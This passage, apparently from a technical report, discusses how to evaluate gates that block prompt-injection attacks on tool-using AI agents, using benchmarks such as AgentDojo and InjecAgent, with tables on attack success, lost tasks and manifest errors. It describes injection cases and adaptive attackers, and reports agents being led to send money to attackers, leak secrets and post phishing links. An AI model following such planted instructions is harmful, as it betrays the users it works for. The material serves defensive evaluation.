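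The main score can miss a fault, such as a missing check on the actual resource, which the 18 attacks didn't reveal. In the targeted test for this fault, a caller makes an authorised read and adds a hint that names a different resource. Without the check, HCP follows the hint and permits a read that the caller isn't entitled to. In other cases, a later check can still stop an attack after an earlier one is removed.

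Removing the approval check also made three attack tests inconclusive, because they needed an approval request to start from and HCP no longer issued one. Someone who read only the attack count could conclude that approvals were unnecessary, although the targeted test showed that a write could now run without approval.

Suites can also test some checks far more heavily than others. In *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026), disabling one of five safeguards caused 15 of 43 tests to fail, while disabling another caused only two to fail. Every safeguard had at least one test that failed without it, but according to the paper, five deliberate faults are too few to prove a suite adequate. The paper also argues that seeing one test fail when a safeguard is removed is more informative than having a large number of tests. AgentCap's suite of 593 tests is therefore hard to judge, because the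 total doesn't show which broken versions the suite would catch.

### When one wrong manifest is enough

A gate can pass all of these tests and still leak data if a tool's manifest is wrong. If one of the manifests that ChainCaps relies on lets confidential data go to any web address, an attacker can use that route even if all the others are accurate.

Karunanithi argues in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (November 2026) that the usual score, the share of attacks a gate blocks, hides this problem. Karunanithi instead counts open catalogues. A catalogue is the set of tools available to an agent, and it is open if the gate accepts at least one route from restricted data to an outside destination.

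The main experiment used 114 real tools from four MCP servers: GitHub, PostHog, LaunchDarkly and Sentry. The developers of OpenAPPA, another gate, had already written rules for these tools, which Karunanithi used as the correct answers. The rules restrict the data from 93 of the tools. Fifteen language models then wrote a manifest for every tool, first from its description alone and then with the policy as well. For each model, the test read data from every restricted tool and tried to send it to an attacker's web address.

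| | Description only | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Manifests that wrongly allowed any web address | 158 of 1,395 | 175 of 1,395 |
| Average share of attacks blocked | 88.7% | 87.5% |
| Open catalogues | 9 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

Manifests that the models wrote from descriptions alone blocked 89% of attacks and left nine of the 15 catalogues open. The policy slightly lowered the blocking rate but reduced the number of open catalogues to six, because two small models made 155 of the 175 remaining errors. A company that compared only the blocking rates would have chosen the set of manifests with more open catalogues.

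At the other extreme, Claude Fable 5.1 made one such error when it had the policy. Its manifests blocked 92 of 93 attacks, and its catalogue was still open.

The relation between the two scores follows from a short formula. Suppose a catalogue depends on *M* independent decisions about what data may leave, and each is wrong with probability *p*. The chance that all of them are right is (1 − *p*)^*M*, so the chance of at least one hole is

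1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*.

With an error rate of 2%, this gives:

*M* = 5: 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

*M* = 60: 1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 70%

In both cases the gate blocks 98% of attacks on average, if the test makes one attempt on each restricted source.

*M* can be much smaller than the number of tools. If someone applies one rule to all 60 confidential sources, the catalogue depends on one decision and *M* is 1. Decisions by the same author can also be related, because a careless author tends to make many mistakes and a careful one few. Karunanithi estimated *M* from this clustering:

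1. In a separate pilot, the 15 models wrote manifests for 19 sensitive sources. With the policy in front of them, they allowed too much in 99 of 285 decisions, or 35%.
2. If the errors had been independent, the number per model would have had a variance of about 19 × 0.35 × 0.65 ≈ 4.3. The actual variance was 39.4, which is *D* = 9.16 times as large before rounding. Five models made no errors, and one made 17.
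3. The excess gives a correlation of *ρ* = (*D* − 1) ÷ (19 − 1) = 8.16 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.45. A value of 0 would mean independent errors, and a value of 1 would mean that each author gets every source right or every source wrong.
4. Karunanithi applied this correlation to simulated catalogues with 200 tools, 60 of them sensitive, and an error rate of 8%. The test found 35% of them open, compared with 99.4% when errors were independent.
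5. The effective *M* is the number of independent decisions that would produce the same risk. Solving 1 − 0.92^*M* = 0.35 gives *M* = ln 0.65 ÷ ln 0.92 ≈ 5.2.

The 95% interval for this estimate is 3.4 to 9.2. When errors cluster, a hole is less likely, but an open catalogue tends to have more holes. The simulated open catalogues had an average of 13.7 wrong sources when errors were clustered, compared with 4.8 when they were independent.

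The company shouldn't assume that its own *M* is about five. Twelve of the 15 authors were small models, and much of the clustering came from the gap between them and the three frontier models. The estimate also assumes that the correlation in the pilot, where errors were common, holds at an error rate of 8%. If five suppliers write their own manifests, their errors may be closer to independent, and the company could then tolerate fewer errors. To keep the chance of an open catalogue at 5%, it could accept an error rate of about 1% with *M* = 5 but only about 0.09% with *M* = 60.

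An open catalogue leads to a breach only if an agent attempts the transfer. But a test can miss an open route if it tries too few destinations. Another simulation used 200-tool catalogues, with independent errors spread across web, email and file permissions as in the pilot without the policy. A test that tried only web addresses found 30% of the catalogues open, while one that also tried email and files found 99% open.

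The maintenance agent's catalogue is small enough to test completely. If it has 20 sensitive sources and three ways for data to leave, the company needs only 60 tests, one for each pair. If the gate accepts even one forbidden transfer, the company should stop the release.

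## Testing the gate with live agents

A gate can decide every call in a hand-written test suite correctly and still cause problems in use, because a live model writes its own calls. Suppose Ines asks the maintenance agent to post a progress note in her team's channel. The test suite's call uses `#billing-team`, but the model might write `billing` or an old alias. If the gate refuses the call, the agent may correct the name, try another tool or give up on the ticket. Scripted tests can't show which it will do, because a script sends the same next call whatever the gate decides.

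Refusals seem to affect what agents do next. In one test with three models, Liu counted write calls that exceeded the agents' grants. Agents made 57 such calls without a gate. On the same tasks with a gate, they proposed 98 under one design and 93 under the other, probably because they tried again after their calls failed.

### How AgentDojo and InjecAgent keep score

Two benchmarks supply most of the live tests described here. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, describe a first version with 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker. Each belongs to one of four simulated environments, and the benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment:

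40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 test cases.

The attacker's instructions sit in data that the agent reads during the task. After each run, ordinary code checks the agent's output and the changes to the environment, such as new emails or payments, to see whether the user and the attacker each got what they wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues avoid using a model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

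AgentDojo reports three scores:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker reaches the goal.

If ticket 412 were a test case, an agent that fixed the rounding error and ignored the stranger's comment would count towards utility under attack, and one that posted the configuration file would count towards attack success. An agent that stopped because of the comment, without doing either, would count towards neither measure.

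*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests a shorter stretch of work. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Each case starts after the agent has called the right tool and received a result that contains the attack. For 30 of the instructions, the attack succeeds if the agent's next action is the harmful call. The other 32 are data thefts, which succeed only if the agent fetches private data and then sends it to the attacker. No real tool runs, so GPT-4 makes up the private data.

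InjecAgent's main score leaves out invalid outputs, such as text that the harness can't parse. If 40 of an agent's 100 outputs are invalid and 12 carry out the attack, the score is 12/60, or 20%, compared with 12% of all outputs. A gate's test report should give both rates, because the gate's refusals might change how often the agent produces invalid output.

### AgentCap with GPT-4o and GPT-5.4

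Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap, which issues a short-lived permission for each approved call, on InjecAgent and on a later version of AgentDojo with 949 attacked cases. Every InjecAgent case contains an attack, so they built 51 clean cases from its user requests to measure lost work. In each pair of figures below, the first is without AgentCap and the second is with it:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success | Utility under attack | Fall in clean tasks completed |
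|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% | 5.9 points |

The drops in attack success are too large to be due to chance. The clean-task losses are much less certain, because they amount to about three and seven of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, and six and three of the 51 clean InjecAgent cases. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each configuration once, and a second run could easily change these counts by a few tasks.

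The table may understate how much AgentCap improves utility under attack. For GPT-4o on AgentDojo without a gate, attack success and utility under attack add up to 119%, so many cases must count as successes for both the user and the attacker. Under AgentDojo's published definition, a harmful side effect should rule out a success for the user. If every successful attack counts as such a side effect, utility was at most 100 − 45.63 = 54.4% without the gate and at least 74.88 − 5.09 = 69.8% with it. By that measure, AgentCap raised GPT-4o's utility under attack by at least 15 points, compared with about one point in the table.

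Some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o exploited gaps in the policy, such as an unprotected argument or an unlabelled field. Others didn't need a tool. For example, if the stranger's comment persuades the agent to tell Ines that the invoices are correct, the harm is in the agent's reply, which a gate on tool calls doesn't check.

The gaps that let attacks through with GPT-4o were still there when GPT-5.4 scored zero, because Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies and froze them before the runs. No attack got through those gaps with GPT-5.4, but one might if the model were different or the attack were better.

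The policies probably also make the clean-task losses look smaller than a company would experience. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote them from the tools' schemas and the descriptions of the benchmark's user tasks. They included no rules against particular attack texts, but they knew which legitimate tasks the gate would have to allow, whereas a company doesn't know what tasks will be in next month's tickets.

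Newer models may also behave differently from GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran AgentDojo on 13 models from six providers and found that their behavior varied substantially. Results from two models from one provider are therefore a narrow basis for predicting how a gate will work with other models.

### The comparison with Progent

In Progent, a model writes the policy for each task. Its designers, Shi and colleagues, report that with GPT-4o it reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing utility. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran the released software, Progent completed 66 clean tasks (68.04%) and AgentCap completed 76 (78.35%). Under attack, the completion rates were 59.64% for Progent and 74.88% for AgentCap. The two researchers also found that fewer attacks succeeded against AgentCap.

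The AgentCap paper attributes Progent's lost tasks to its generated policies, which often restrict an argument to values expected from the user's request, so a legitimate call with an unexpected value fails. For a protected argument, AgentCap accepts any value that appears in trusted data.

In their tests of Progent, Shi and colleagues left out two travel attacks that only steer the agent towards a different hotel, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao included them. People who knew the benchmark's tasks wrote AgentCap's policies in advance, while a model had to write Progent's during each task, so some of AgentCap's lead may come from that preparation rather than its design.

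Progent's results also depend on who approves changes to the policy. Attack success was 2.5% when the initial policy never changed. The 1.0% figure comes from approving every change automatically, to simulate a careless user. Attack success fell to 0% with a human reviewer, but Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer had strong security awareness and would reject any attempt to add an attacker's address. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that many real reviewers would do worse.

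### Liu's tests on 24 tasks

Liu tested newer models with the central runtime and the gateway-and-service design from the architecture comparison. Liu used a fixed rule to select 24 AgentDojo tasks for the test and eight others for choosing the attacks. Liu froze the tasks, attacks and scoring before the first test request, so the gates and attacks could not be adjusted to suit the results.

Both gates had the same grants, which allowed every read but only those writes that the benchmark's reference solution makes. Each model was due to do each of the 24 tasks without a gate and with each of the two gates. In each of these three setups, it would do the task once without an attack and once with each of two kinds of attack, for a total of 24 × 3 × 3 = 216 sessions per model.

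For each session, Liu recorded whether the attack text reached the model, whether the model then attempted the attacker's goal, whether the gate blocked the attempt and whether the attacker achieved the goal. A call counted as an attempt if it would have achieved the goal when run on a copy of the environment.

GPT-6.1 Sol received the attack text in 141 of 144 attacked sessions and never attempted the attacker's goal, with or without a gate. The gate's interception rate, the share of attempts it blocked, is therefore undefined for this model.

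DeepSeek V4 Pro did make attempts, although only 128 of its 216 sessions ran. All of the attempts came from attacks that presented the attacker's goal as an unfinished part of the user's task:

| Set-up | Sessions with an attempt | Attempted calls blocked | Attacker goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 4 of 17 | None | 4 |
| Gateway and service | 4 of 16 | 7 of 7 | 0 |
| Central runtime | 1 of 13 | 3 of 3 | 0 |

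Without a gate, the agent sent money to the attacker, posted a secret on a web page, removed a user from a workspace and sent a colleague a phishing link. Both gates blocked every attempted call. The agent made fewer attempts under the central runtime, but that was due to the model's behavior in those sessions and doesn't make the central runtime the better gate.

Even if the ten blocked calls were an independent random sample, they would be compatible with a gate that let through up to 26% of the calls it should block, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. They are weaker evidence than that because they came from only five sessions. The difference in goals reached between gated and ungated sessions wasn't statistically significant. Liu's scripted attacks tested the gates' decisions more widely, but the live sessions showed that a current model does propose such calls.

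### Refused calls and lost tasks

The two gates also refused 40 calls that weren't aimed at the attacker's goal. Of these, 15 had a different date or time from the reference solution, 10 a different channel name, eight a different title, and five a different city and postal code. The other two used a tool that the reference solution didn't.

In 13 cases, an agent completed a task without a gate but failed the matching session with one. The gate may not have caused all of these failures, because agents sometimes fail a task they completed before. With no attack, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 19 of the 24 tasks without a gate, and 16 and 17 with the two gates. The 95% intervals for these losses extend to zero.

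A follow-up on 24 other tasks gives a clearer estimate because it used three more models. When there was no attack, these models completed 68 of 69 scored sessions without a gate, 60 of 68 with the gateway-and-service design and 59 of 67 with the central runtime. Each gate reduced completion from about 99% to about 88%.

Looser formatting rules probably wouldn't recover those tasks, because they made no difference when Liu replayed the 241 writes that the gates refused in these two studies. In 219 cases, the call differed from the reference solution in substance, such as a different date or object. Another 15 used a tool missing from the reference solution, and Liu couldn't classify six. The remaining call had a harmless difference in a field that the tool never reads.

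A write can differ in substance from the reference solution and still be acceptable. If a user asks for a meeting about the budget, "Budget review" and "Budget meeting" are both sensible titles, but the reference solution contains only one. The company could avoid some refusals by fixing the arguments that carry authority, such as the channel or the payee, and leaving the others unrestricted. Approving everything would be unsafe, since it let four attacks through in the replay. The replay also stopped at the first refused write in each run, so it doesn't show how many of the lost tasks the agents would have finished.

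### Timeouts, unattempted attacks and lost work

Three common mistakes can make a gate look better than it is. The simplest is to count a timeout as a blocked attack. Four of DeepSeek's 45 sessions without a gate (9%) ended inconclusively, for example because they ran out of time or turns, compared with 16 of 83 (19%) with a gate. Counting these sessions as prevention would have credited the gates for agents that got stuck. An agent that runs out of time may have been one call away from the attacker's goal. Under Liu's rule for timeouts, these sessions don't count as prevention, but an attack still counts as a success if it took effect before the session ended.

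Testers can also credit the gate for the model's own behaviour. Let *a* be the share of attacked sessions in which the agent attempts the attacker's goal, and *b* the share of those sessions in which the gate stops it. The attack success rate is then

*a* × (1 − *b*).

With GPT-6.1 Sol, *a* was 0, so the result is 0 for any value of *b*. It would be misleading to say that the gates "stopped" the attack in all 96 gated sessions with attacks, because the result would have been the same if they had allowed every call. To measure the gate's contribution, testers have to record attempts and run the same attacks without the gate.

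In Shi and colleagues' tests, that contribution depended heavily on the model. Progent reduced attack success by 38.9 percentage points with GPT-4o, but by only 6.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4, because only 6.8% of attacks on that model succeeded without Progent.

The third mistake is to report how often attacks succeed without reporting how much legitimate work the gate blocked. Li, Cao and Xiao compared ToolFence, their gate, which checks where sensitive arguments come from, with other defences on AgentDojo, using Llama 3.3 70B. One of those defences, AttriGuard, replays each proposed call with less influence from untrusted text to test whether that text caused the call.

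| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 59.8% | 47.7% |
| Filtering the tool list | 2.1% | 42.3% | 40.1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| ToolFence | 0% | 57.5% | 55.2% |

Three defences tie at 0% attack success but complete between 37.1% and 57.5% of clean tasks, so attack success alone isn't enough to choose between them. The last column also shows that a gate can increase the amount of work an agent finishes under attack, probably because an agent that fails to carry out the attacker's instructions can return to the user's task. ToolFence's designers ran this comparison, so another team needs to confirm ToolFence's lead.

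Scoring errors can also make a gate look less effective than it is. AgentDojo scores one of its messaging attacks as successful if the harmful call appears in the session record, even if the gate blocked it. Shi and colleagues noticed this and corrected the affected results by hand.

### Attackers who adapt to the gate

Most of the attacks above used text written without a particular gate in mind. A real attacker can study how the gate decides and change the attack until it works. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is very easy to build a defence against any one specific attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks. They also suggest trying several attacks on each case and counting a success if any of them works. If three attacks each succeed in a different 2% of cases, an attacker who picks the best one for each case succeeds in 6%.

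Shi and colleagues tested Progent with three adaptive attacks that tried to make the model that updates the policy grant extra permissions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* also points out this weakness. Progent approved every change automatically, which favoured the attacker, yet attack success rose only slightly. This is encouraging, but the attacks only tried to widen the policy. They didn't test whether hostile text could narrow a refund permission until it allowed refunds only to the stranger's account.

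Liu's follow-up also used an adaptive attacker, who knew the goal of the attack and the calls in the reference solution. If the first attempt failed, a model read the record of the session and rewrote the attack once. The test reached a clear result in 209 of the 216 combinations of task, model and set-up, and no agent attempted the attacker's goal in any of those 209. That includes the agents without a gate, so the result doesn't show how well the gates resist adaptive attacks. A determined attacker would also put in far more effort than one rewrite.

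ToolFence's results suggest that it protects less well against stronger attacks. With the model Qwen3-max, no AgentDojo attack succeeded against ToolFence. On AgentLAB, the benchmark behind the long attacks mentioned earlier, 29.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 76.3% without a defence. AgentLAB's attacker refines each text in advance, but the texts were then fixed, so they weren't tuned to ToolFence. An attacker who could keep adjusting them might do better.

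Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao report no test of AgentCap against an adaptive attacker. Mellafe Zuvic's adaptive test of ScopeGate sent calls straight to the gate, with no agent doing a user's task. Progent's test is the only one of these examples in which a live agent worked behind the gate and an attacker who adapted to the gate had a measurable, though small, effect on the result. Other gates may have had such tests, but a buyer can't infer that from a low attack success rate.

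The company can design a more demanding test for the maintenance agent. The test should include a model that is easy to fool, because a model that never attempts the attack gives the gate nothing to block. The attacker should see the gate's reasons for refusal, as in the ScopeGate test, and have many attempts. The attacker should also know the policy, so that it can look for an unprotected tool argument, such as the chat tool's `also_send_to`.
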